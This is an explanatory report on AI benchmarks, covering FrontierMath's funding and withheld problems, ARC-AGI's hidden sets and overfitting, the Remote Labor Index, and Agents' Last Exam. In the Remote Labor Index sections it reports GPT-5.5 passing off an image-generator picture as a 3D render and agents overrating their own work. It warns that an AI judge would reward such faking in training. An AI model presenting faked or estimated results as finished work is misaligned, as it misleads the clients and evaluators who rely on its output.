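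OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the company commissioned 300 problems, owns them and could see them and their solutions. The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch asked before the November release but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement, and even then Epoch didn't explain what OpenAI could see. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to the arrangement. Many of the mathematicians hadn't known about it, and The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most had believed only Epoch would use their work.

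Epoch replied that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One commenter urged Epoch to get this in writing and offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse. Even a developer that keeps such a promise can benefit from access. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* includes the argument that a company that can run the test at will can use the scores to decide which model changes to keep.

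Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part. It was also still preparing a set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so it had no finished set of this kind when OpenAI announced o3's record. For Tier 4, a harder group of problems added in July 2025, Epoch went further and withheld some problems completely. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the division for the original version of the test:

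| Part of the test | Private problems | OpenAI has problem and solution | OpenAI has only the problem | OpenAI has neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 237 | 53 | 0 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 0 | 20 |

Withholding only the solution protects a test less than withholding the problem too, because a company that has the problem can pay a mathematician to solve it or can write practice problems that need the same methods.

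### Scores on shared and withheld problems

If OpenAI's access had raised its models' scores, the models should have done better on the problems shared with OpenAI than on the withheld ones. Epoch AI published this comparison for three models in *FrontierMath Tier 4* (October 2025), *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and its post on GPT-5.4.

| Model | Part of the test | Shared problems solved | Withheld problems solved |
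|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

All three models scored higher on the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had never received than on the ones it had. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the Tiers 1–3 problems OpenAI had, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

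The Tier 4 results don't rule out a small benefit from access, because the withheld problems may be easier. If the two groups were equally hard, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur only about 3% of the time. If the model could solve 10% of the shared problems without memorized answers, memorizing the answers to another 8% would raise its score on them to 18%. Results from other companies' models could settle this, since only OpenAI had access. If those models showed the same gap, the difference in difficulty would explain it.

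There is better evidence that a high score didn't require access. Anthropic had no copy of the solutions, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the leaderboards when Epoch released a corrected version of the test in June 2026.

Joel Hass, a mathematician who had written one of the problems GPT-5.2 Pro solved, suggested a harder formulation, and the model solved that too. This is another sign of real ability, because the new formulation wasn't in OpenAI's copy of the test, so the model could not have memorized the answer from there.

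Even when a problem is private, published work may contain a shortcut to its solution. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch allows models to look up papers, and finding the right one is a useful research skill, but the problem then tests less of the reasoning its author had in mind.

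### Why ARC-AGI has two hidden sets

ARC-AGI is a series of tests from the ARC Prize Foundation. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe three sets of puzzles for the second version, ARC-AGI-2:

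- 400 public training puzzles, which anyone can practice on
- 120 semi-private puzzles, which are unpublished but have been sent to AI companies' servers
- 120 private puzzles, which the organizers use for the final scores in a yearly competition

ARC-AGI's semi-private set exists because commercial models run on their developers' servers. To test one, the organizers have to send it each puzzle in full, and the company could keep a copy that later ends up in training data, even by accident. The organizers don't send the answers, but that does little to protect puzzles that ordinary people can solve. It protects FrontierMath better, since a Tier 4 problem can take an expert weeks. Epoch's 20 withheld problems are also semi-private, because Epoch typed them into the ChatGPT website to test GPT-5.2 Pro.

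The private set avoids this risk because competitors submit programs that run without contacting an AI company. This excludes the strongest models, so the most secure set doesn't directly measure the best AI. The competition's best score in 2025 was 24%, while Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% on ARC-AGI-2 with a scaffold that repeatedly revised its answers.

The organizers also had two people take the private puzzles of the first version of ARC-AGI. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every puzzle. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and the organizers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 therefore describes a group's combined results. A puzzle that only two out of ten people solved would still count as solvable, so one person working alone would probably score well below 100%.

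### How a hidden test can still be overfitted

A competitor can learn about hidden tasks from scores alone. If a program's answer to one of 120 tasks changes and its score rises by 1/120, the new answer must be right. Few people do this deliberately, but many change their program, submit it, and keep the change if the score rises. After enough rounds, the program overfits, becoming better suited to those 120 tasks than to others of the same kind, even if no task has leaked.

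Luck adds to the problem when someone picks the best of many results. Take 20 models that can each solve half of all such tasks. On a test of 120 tasks, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 120) ≈ 4.6 percentage points.

The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 58.5%. On 120 new tasks it would average 50%, like the other 19.

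Limiting submissions reduces both effects. With three models instead of 20, the winner's expected advantage falls from 8.5 points to 3.9. Organizers can also round scores, for example to the nearest 5 points, so that changing one answer, worth 0.8 points, usually won't change the reported score. Rounding does little to reduce the effect of luck, though, since the best of 20 models would still tend to have a reported score of 55% or 60% instead of 50%.

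The most effective remedy is to decide the result on a final set that no one has received scores on. In the 2025 competition, 1,455 teams made 15,154 entries, or about ten each. Teams saw their scores on the semi-private puzzles during the competition, and the private puzzles decided the prizes. Splitting the tasks into two sets makes each score less precise, since a single set of 240 tasks would reduce the standard deviation in the example from 4.6 points to 3.2. A final set also loses some of its value once people have seen their results on it and can enter again.

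FrontierMath's withheld problems serve a similar purpose. Epoch can limit how often it tests a model, but not how often OpenAI runs the problems it owns, so only the withheld problems can show whether repeated use of the others has inflated a score.

Chollet and colleagues describe another form of overfitting that a final set doesn't prevent. If the hidden puzzles closely resemble the public ones, a model trained heavily on public puzzles will do well on both. They found a sign of such training in Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC's files represent colors as numbers, and the test prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colors, yet in its reasoning the model correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta.

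This shows that the model had learned ARC's data well, but not that any hidden puzzle had leaked. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether the training was deliberate or how many points it added. The gain is also partly real, since a model that improves at a type of puzzle through practice has learned a skill, even if a narrow one.

Randomly splitting tasks into public and private sets helps benchmark makers detect memorized answers. But it also makes the two sets as similar as possible, so practice on the public tasks improves scores on both, and comparing the scores can't reveal the effect of that practice. Detecting it requires a new type of task. ARC Prize took this approach with ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the grids with interactive games.

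### How models ran out of FrontierMath problems

Secrecy had also made mistakes in FrontierMath harder to find, because most outsiders could not see the problems. OpenAI's access, which had caused the earlier dispute, helped expose the mistakes. According to henry, the company noticed more errors than expected while testing its models. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems as corrected and 12 as removed, or 42% of the original 350.

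Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If the answer key was wrong for all 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the old version. Part of the rise from GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% to the scores on the new version therefore comes from the corrections.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports these scores on the corrected Tier 4:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |
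| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% |

Two of the 43 remaining problems are public, and Epoch normally scores models on the other 41. Astra's 97.6% matches 40 correct answers out of 41, so it almost certainly includes problems that Epoch had withheld from OpenAI. Even if all seven removed problems were among the 20 withheld, 13 of those 20 would remain. Astra missed only one problem, so it must have solved at least 12 of those 13. If OpenAI hasn't received more problems since the original division, memorized solutions can't explain the result.

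By late September, AI models had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, and Epoch called the tier saturated. Astra solved the last one, which Jay Pantone of Marquette University had written. Pantone said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch suggested on its page of sample problems that some might resist AI for decades. Models solved all of them within about 14 months. Withholding problems made it clear that the final scores reflected ability, but it didn't prevent saturation, because the models had learned to solve problems they had never seen. Models also reached high scores on public coding tests, but memorized fixes make it much harder to tell how much of that rise reflects ability.

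### What 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 means

ARC-AGI-3 puts the player in a simple turn-based game with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is, then reach it in few actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main scores for Astra, both on the semi-private set:

- 62.7% with the standard scaffold, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down
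- 99.9% with a scaffold that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations

The second set-up is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move, but the first is safer for comparing models with each other. OpenAI lists Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but mentions special settings only for Astra. Astra's 62.7% would still be well ahead of both.

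Because the set is semi-private, some of its games could have leaked when ARC Prize tested earlier models. Astra's dependence on memory is evidence against this. At low reasoning effort, it scored 17.5% with the standard scaffold and 98.0% with the other. A model that already knew the games should have depended less on remembering what it had just worked out. In its notes from some of the games, Astra also recorded where objects were and what each control did. Practice on similar public games could still have helped, as it did with the earlier puzzles.

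For the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, paying each $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. With the better scaffold, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. A typical successful player would beat the median on only about half of the levels, so Astra was clearly more efficient.

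The baseline leaves out people who failed a level, which makes it harder to beat than one that included everyone who tried. But participants earned a bonus for finishing a game, not for saving actions, and might have used fewer if they had been paid for efficiency. ARC Prize also did not select participants for skill at puzzles. Astra therefore surpassed ordinary people on these games, but expert players could still be better.

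### Using a test once, or asking what no one knows

A benchmark can avoid both leaks and repeated scoring by using each task only once. In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave each of five AI systems 24 hours to solve ten new problems. Thirty experts graded the anonymized solutions, and the project published everything, including the problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and ProofCouncil, a scaffold built on Astra, solved nine. Every problem was solved by at least one system, so even new tasks may soon be too easy to distinguish the best systems. Each round also requires new problems and another panel of experts.

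Epoch has tried the opposite approach with a public test whose answers no one knew. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* contains 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. Solutions will eventually appear in training data, so Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* proposes leaving out problems solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing models on the rest.

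With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. No mathematician was known to have solved any of the 68.

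## Remote Labor Index: private freelance projects judged against paid professionals

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, tests AI systems on 240 freelance projects, 230 of them private. Evaluators compare the AI's work with what a professional delivered. The index combines the private tasks of APEX, which has no human scores, with the human comparison of GDPval, whose published scores come from public tasks. The best AI system completed 6 projects at launch. Claude Fable 5 completed 38 in July 2026, although it worked under better conditions than the systems tested at launch.

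### How old freelance jobs became a test

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for single projects, and bought their past work for an average of $41 per project. From the 550 projects first collected, the researchers kept those with complete instructions and a result that a client would accept. They added as many as 33 pieces of work found online, with the makers' permission. Each project consists of a client's brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable.

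The projects took the professionals 28.9 hours and cost $633 on average, but a few very large ones raise both figures. The medians are 11.5 hours and $200, and the maximums are 450 hours and $22,500. The freelancers were experienced, with an average of 89 earlier jobs on Upwork, but dividing the average cost by the average time gives only about $22 an hour, compared with $119 for TasteVal's experts.

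The human baseline contains only successful projects, because freelancers chose which old projects to sell and the researchers dropped any that fell short of the brief. Freelancers hired at random would sometimes deliver poor work or give up, so they would score below 100%. How far below is unknown, because no second freelancer did the projects.

Mazeika and colleagues kept 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. They left out work that needs physical labor, a team or conversation with the client, and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out anything that evaluators couldn't open in a web browser, including mobile apps, and most legal work, because it involves personal data. They excluded several categories of writing partly because AI could already do many of the projects, and this exclusion lowered the scores at launch.

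### A bathroom, six furniture layouts and a faked picture

One of the ten public projects is an apartment redesign. The client supplies a scanned floor plan from the property register, photographs of the bathroom and extra measurements. The freelancer has to design three versions of the bathroom and six furniture layouts, then choose one layout and draw detailed plans for it. The work took the freelancer 22 hours, according to Brand and Burnham.

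The files for each bathroom must include at least three realistic pictures, called renders, a sheet of materials and the 3D model. The chosen layout also needs separate plans for lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet installation. The client's floor plan is in meters, but the furniture plans must be in feet and inches, so a 2.4-meter wall becomes 7 feet 10½ inches. A mistake in tracing the original plan would carry over into every later drawing.

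The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows three models' attempts at this project in 2026. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, but made it with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was a crude, untextured shape that a client could not have used to move the sink and see the result. Claude Fable 5 produced the most accurate floor plan and the most detailed 3D model of the three, but even its work wasn't good enough for a client to accept.

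### How three evaluators reach a verdict

Three evaluators independently read the brief, look through the professional's files and then examine the AI's. Each decides whether the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. If the professional's work has a small flaw, the evaluators must not penalize the AI for a similar one. A project passes by majority vote, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

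Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics. They found that a design could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional, so they switched to a single overall judgment.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is almost automatic when nearly everything fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree 95% of the time. Better evidence comes from the researchers, who re-examined every accepted deliverable, which makes false successes unlikely. They also checked 50 random comparisons for wrongly rejected work and found none. But a sample of 50 can't rule out an error rate as high as 5.8%, which would make the true launch score about 8% instead of 2.5%.

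Two other features of the procedure could bias the results. Evaluators know which deliverable is the AI's, and their training covers common faults in AI work, so they may judge it more harshly than GDPval's graders, who see unlabeled files. But they averaged only 11.4 minutes per verdict, with a limit of about 20. That was enough when many submissions were obviously broken. As AI work improves, its remaining faults will be harder to find, and quick reviews could start to favor the AI.

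### From 6 projects to 38

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, lists automation rates without margins of error. Each rate corresponds to a whole number of projects out of 240, and the 95% intervals below are calculated from those counts.

| System | Results published | Projects completed | Automation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 6 | 2.5% | 1.2–5.3% |
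| Claude Opus 4.6 (in Claude Cowork) | February 2026 | 10 | 4.2% | 2.3–7.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 15 | 6.3% | 3.8–10.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 20 | 8.3% | 5.5–12.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 38 | 15.8% | 11.8–21.0% |

Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but Opus 4.6 and Manus differ by only four projects. The top score rose more than sixfold in about nine months, though because the starting count was only six projects, the true increase could be from about threefold to fifteenfold.

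In October 2025 Scale AI argued that a 97.5% failure rate did not support fears of imminent, widespread automation. That reasonably described the models of the time, but a score near zero gives little indication of how close the failures are to success. Evaluators therefore also compare pairs of AI deliverables and convert the results into Elo ratings, with the human professionals fixed at 1000. At launch, Manus had a rating of 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 411, which means Manus's work would be judged better about 64% of the time. Their automation rates, 2.5% and 0.8%, differed by only four projects.

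Automation rates miss some progress, such as the improvement between two AI attempts at a ring design that both count as zero. The client wants an existing engagement ring with a differently cut stone, delivered as a 3D model and as pictures in two colors of gold. In the first attempt, one of the failures Scale AI described at launch, the AI ignored the client's file and sent two generated pictures of rings that didn't match each other. Fable 5 made a recognizable 3D ring, but the small claws holding the stone were crudely rounded.

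Early reports gave Fable 5 a slightly higher score of 16.1%, among them Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*. Anthropic had suspended the model on June 12, three days after its release, to comply with a US government order, and restored it on July 1, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* recounts. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had therefore scored only 218 of the 240 projects. The figures fit together:

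- 35 of 218 is 16.1%, the first published score.
- 35 of 240 is 14.6%, the score if Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects.
- 38 of 240 is 15.8%, the final score, so Fable 5 apparently completed 3 of the 22.

Three of 22 is close to the model's average, which makes sense if the missing projects were ordinary. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the Center for AI Safety described them as evenly spread over fields and difficulty.

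According to Mazeika and colleagues and the leaderboard, the scores are based on the 230 private projects. But a score of 2.5% would mean 5.75 of 230 projects, while all the published rates match whole numbers of projects out of 240, so the scores evidently include the ten public projects. The effect is small. Fable 5's score on the private projects alone would be about 12% if it had completed all ten public projects and 16.5% if it had completed none.

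The July results are the latest published, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since, so 15.8% probably understates what AI can do on these projects now. Other summaries are even more out of date. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, for example, still listed current scores in the low single digits in November 2026.

### How much of the rise came from better testing

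The first agents, with their one-hour limit and little suitable software, spent an average of only $2.34 per project out of an allowed $30. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety had changed almost everything about the set-up:

- Models had up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics chip if they needed one.
- They worked on a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D work and Kdenlive for video.
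- They ran in the coding scaffolds that their own developers sell, with an added ability to see the screen, click and type.
- A second AI agent, the critic, inspected each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision.
- The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5.

More time and software did little to help Claude Opus 4.5, which completed 9 projects, three more than Manus. When the benchmark launched, GPT-5 completed 2 projects with a full desktop and 4 with a command line. That difference could be chance, but there was no sign that better tools alone would have brought a large improvement.

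The count rose from 10 with Opus 4.6 to 20 with Opus 4.8, but the set-up changed along with the model. The critic probably helped, because agents tend to overrate their own work and the Center for AI Safety found that extra spending produced better deliverables with the critic. The center did not publish a comparison of scores with and without it.

The increase from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is the best evidence that the models themselves improved. Both ran in Claude Code with the same time limit, software and critic, and the count rose from 20 to 38. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but it also costs more per token, and the organizers set both limits high enough that most projects would finish within them. Most of the 18 extra projects are probably due to the model, though some may be due to the larger budget.

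Running an old model in the new set-up would separate the effect of the set-up from the effect of the model. If Opus 4.6 scored 7% there, for instance, the set-up would account for about 3 of the 12 points between its original score and Fable 5's, and the change of model would account for the other 9. The split would still depend on which model the organizers reran, because a stronger model may gain more from a critic's advice or a 3D program than a weaker one.

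For a client, it hardly matters whether the model or the set-up improved, since anyone can give an AI more time and a critic. The cost does matter. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on each of the 240 projects, the total would have been $36,000, or about $950 for each project it completed. That is more than the $633 a freelancer charged on average. A client who tried the AI first on every project, and hired a freelancer whenever it failed, would save money only if an attempt cost less than

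0.158 × $633 = $100,

before paying anyone to check the work. Actual spending was below the limit on most projects, so Fable 5 may have met this condition. A sensible client would also try the AI only on projects that suit it, where the success rate is higher.

### Why an automated judge passed too much work

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tested an automated judge as a replacement. The judge, built from a leading AI model, opens the AI's and the professional's deliverables in real programs and inspects them to assess whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted its strictness on four older systems (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max) until it passed about 3% of their work, close to the 3.3% that human evaluators accepted. They then used it on two newer models.

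| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older systems (used for tuning) | 3.3% | about 3% | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge passed 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 15. Other reasonable settings for its strictness gave similar errors.

Tuning made the judge's average correct for the older systems but didn't train it to recognize good work. At launch, about 18% of AI deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, faults that are easy to notice. Newer models produce complete files that look right, and their remaining faults are often hidden inside a 3D model or a layered drawing.

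Suppose the judge wrongly passes 40% of the deliverables that look good but have a hidden fault. If these make up 5% of an older model's work and 30% of a newer model's, the judge overstates the older model's score by 2 points and the newer model's by 12, about as much as it did for GPT-5.5. The overstatement grows in this example, even though the judge's error rate stays the same, because the newer model is better at the part of the work that the judge can check.

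GPT-5.5's picture of a bathroom, for example, looks professional, and an evaluator can discover that it's fake only by opening the 3D model and looking at the shapes. Current AI agents lack the skill with 3D software to do this, so an AI judge shares the weaknesses of the models it grades. Using such a judge to train a model would reward the model for faking renders.

The judge did better at ranking. Its ranking of the systems had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It placed both new models well above the old ones, and it put GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 within a point of each other. It could therefore be useful for checking whether a new model is an improvement, though it would be a poor guide to the size of the improvement.

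OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval also agreed with experts less often than experts agreed with each other, but that test showed no comparable inflation on newer models. The Remote Labor Index result is a reason to distrust the very large leads over human experts in the AI-judged GDPval-AA results reported in June 2026. The inflation may be smaller there because most GDPval deliverables are documents and spreadsheets, which an AI can inspect more easily than a 3D model.

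### Longer projects were no harder for AI

METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that tasks are harder for AI when they take people longer. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by the professionals' working time, models' success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the hours increased.

A time horizon isn't meaningful when a model succeeds more often on longer projects. Suppose a model completes 15.8% of projects that take a person 11.5 hours, and its odds of success rise by about 10% with each doubling of human time. METR's formula would then give a 50% time horizon of more than 100 years and predict even higher success rates on longer projects.

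The likely reason is that the kinds of work that take people longest aren't always the hardest for models. A skilled person can quickly transcribe a piece of music or test a fast-moving game, but models still fail at both. Digital art and programming can take a person hours, while a model finishes in minutes.

The data are too limited to rule out a gentle decline. Professionals reported hours for only 84% of the projects, often as round numbers from memory. If the roughly 200 timed projects were split into four equal groups, Fable 5's success rate in each would have a standard error of about 5 points. But a decline as steep as the one on METR's type of task would be easy to see. At the slope used in the earlier METR example, a model that completed 35% of 3-hour projects would complete only about 5% of 48-hour ones.

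Longer projects may still be harder within a single field. Imagine a test with two kinds of project:

| Kind of work | Success on 10-hour projects | Success on 40-hour projects |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 30% | 20% |
| Music transcription | 10% | 0% |

If illustrations make up a quarter of the 10-hour projects and three quarters of the 40-hour ones, the overall success rate is 15% at both lengths. Human time is a useful measure of difficulty within each kind of work here, but not when the two are combined. METR's horizons could therefore be valid for software without showing whether a model can do a week of an architect's work.

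The same problem affects comparisons between benchmarks. The freelance projects take people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, and models do much worse on them. The type of work is a better explanation for the low scores than length, since length made no difference within the index. Most of the projects require video, sound, drawings or 3D models, all of which AI handles less well than text.

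### The tilt toward visual work

Brand and Burnham say this emphasis comes from the evaluation method, which requires work that people can judge by looking or listening. Mazeika and colleagues call the collection "highly representative" of remote work, and show that its mix of projects is closer to Upwork's than GDPval's is. But their comparison counts Upwork's categories of work rather than its jobs, and they acknowledge in an appendix that the jobs are more concentrated in software.

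The automation rate therefore can't be read as the share of remote work that AI can do. Suppose that writing and the kinds of software the index leaves out made up 30% of all freelance jobs, and that Fable 5 could complete 60% of them. Its rate over all jobs would be

0.7 × 15.8% + 0.3 × 60% = 29%,

almost twice the published figure. Work that requires talking to clients or managing a team is missing too, and including it might lower the rate. The trend is also specific to the mix. Models that improved mainly at 3D design would rise quickly on this index, even if their effect on most remote workers was small.

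### Finished work on the web and private files on servers

Agents can browse the web while they work, and some of the professionals' deliverables are online. The briefs can't be found by searching, and Mazeika and colleagues replaced company names and logos in the projects. They also block websites known to show the finished work. Brand and Burnham note that archives and other sites may hold copies, but they expect the overall effect to be small.

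The nature of the work also limits the damage, since a model that finds, say, the original animation for an advertisement gets useful ideas but still has to make its own. The risk is greatest for the projects that the researchers found online, which number at most 33. If Fable 5 had completed eight of these only because of copying, excluding them would lower its count from 38 to 30, still three times the previous record.

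Like ARC-AGI's semi-private puzzles, the 230 private projects pass through AI companies' servers during testing, though normally without the professional's deliverable. But the automated judge had to open both the AI's deliverable and the professional's, so if it ran on a commercial model, an AI company's servers have also received the professional's work. There's no evidence that any company has trained on it. Comparing scores on public and private projects couldn't reveal such training, because both groups would have been exposed, and ten public projects are too few for a useful comparison.

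## Agents' Last Exam and Epoch's own office tasks: tests that models still fail

Claude Fable 5 failed about five in six of the Remote Labor Index's projects, many of which call for 3D models, video or sound. AI models also fail tasks in two other tests from 2026, which cover a wider range of computer work. Agents' Last Exam draws its tasks from 55 fields, including radiology, finance and manufacturing. The Epoch Automation Reports use ordinary tasks from Epoch AI's office.

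### From finished projects to exam questions

For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked more than 250 experts for projects they had already completed, usually over days or weeks. One project simulates molten plastic flowing into a mold. The model receives the mold's design, a list of process settings and an empty results file. It has to run the simulation in Moldex3D, a specialist engineering program, and report pressures, times and weights to within 1% of the correct values. Claude Opus 4.7 set up the simulation properly but estimated some of the figures instead of reading them from finished results. It scored 0.476 out of 1.

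The researchers chose the fields by searching the occupations in O*NET for work that people can do at a computer. They grouped this work into 51 fields and added four newer ones. The full benchmark has 1,490 tasks. Sun and colleagues describe the contributors as industry experts, but most of the institutions they list are universities. Some of the hardest tasks are research calculations, such as working out how silicon absorbs light, so the test covers a good deal of academic work as well as commercial work.

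Computer programs grade 93.2% of the task types without any AI judge. In one manufacturing task, the model writes instructions for a machine tool. If the tool would collide with something, the score is zero. Otherwise a program compares 10,000 points on the simulated part with a reference part and calculates

score = 0.7a + 0.3b,

where a is the share of points within 0.3 mm of the reference and b is the share within 2 mm. A part with 95% of its points within 0.3 mm and the rest within 2 mm scores 0.965. That counts toward the model's average score but not toward its full pass rate, the share of tasks that earn full credit.

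Grading by program is cheap and repeatable, and it avoids the kind of AI judge that passed too much work in the Remote Labor Index. But the makers rework or drop any proposed task that can only be graded by asking an AI model whether the result looks right, so a persuasive strategy memo would be hard to include.

### Scores at launch and since

Sun and colleagues published about 150 tasks in three slightly overlapping tiers. Near-Term has 67 tasks that models can partly do, Full-Spectrum has 55 tasks that cover every field, and Last-Exam has the 38 hardest. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, had the best overall pass rate at launch, 24.0%. It passed 38.1% of the Near-Term tasks, 22.7% of the Full-Spectrum tasks and none of the Last-Exam tasks. The best result on Last-Exam was one task passed out of 38, and the average pass rate on that tier was below 1%.

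Scores have risen quickly since then. The table adds a July result from Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of the university center that co-leads the benchmark. Later results come from two leaderboards, *Agents' Last Exam* and *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, both run by Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark. The second leaderboard uses a revised set of 122 public tasks.

| Model | Scaffold | Original public tasks | Version 1.1 |
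|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 22.0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 24.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 30.6% | 30.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 34.2% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | ALE-Claw | – | 45.9% |

The 16-point rise from Fable 5 to Opus 5.5 is the clearest sign of progress, because both models ran in Claude Code on the original tasks and a rise that large is unlikely to be chance. Comparing Gemini 4 Carbon's 45.9% on version 1.1 with the 24.0% at launch would overstate progress, since GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 both scored 5 to 8 points higher on version 1.1 than on the original tasks. The version 1.1 results include no separate scores for the hardest tier. They are also weak evidence of which model is best, because Gemini 4 Carbon passed only four more tasks than GPT-6 Astra.

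Scaffolds make some of the other comparisons unreliable. Sun and colleagues concluded that the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice of scaffold, based on how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did in several scaffolds. But GPT-5.4's pass rate in their tests ranges from 7.2% in Codex to 20.5% in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the pass rate roughly tripled in Codex but rose by less than one point in OpenClaw.

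### A private pool without the hardest tasks

About 90% of the tasks are private, but all the scores above are for the public ones. Some of the rise could come from developers tuning their models to those public tasks. They have a reason to do this, since OpenAI used the benchmark as its main outside test when it released GPT-5.6 in July.

To protect the benchmark, the makers plan to move private tasks into the public set about every six months and retire old public ones. The official ranking would use tasks that are still hidden. At 150 tasks per rotation, the roughly 1,340 private tasks would last about four and a half years. The makers also plan to expand the benchmark to 5,000 tasks.

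The makers published every task in the hardest tier, so it has no private reserve. When Sun and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the full collection, it scored higher than on the public tasks alone, because the private tasks are easier on average. Future public sets will therefore be easier too, unless experts write more tasks for the hardest tier.

That run could still help detect tuning. If a later model improved much more on the public tasks than on the private ones, exposure would be a likely reason, though the difference in difficulty would make this less certain.

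### What a near-zero score means without a human one

Sun and colleagues report no human scores or measured completion times. They say only that the experts' projects took days or weeks, while Berkeley RDI says hours to weeks. The experts had also chosen their own projects and knew them well, unlike a second professional attempting the same work.

The models had at most five hours per task, but this limit hardly affected their results. Only 6.4% of runs on the hardest tier reached it, so removing it could have raised the pass rate there by at most about 6 points. A person given five hours to do a week's work would almost certainly fail, so a fair human test would need a longer limit, and perhaps a team for some tasks, as Barton suggested for difficult accounting work.

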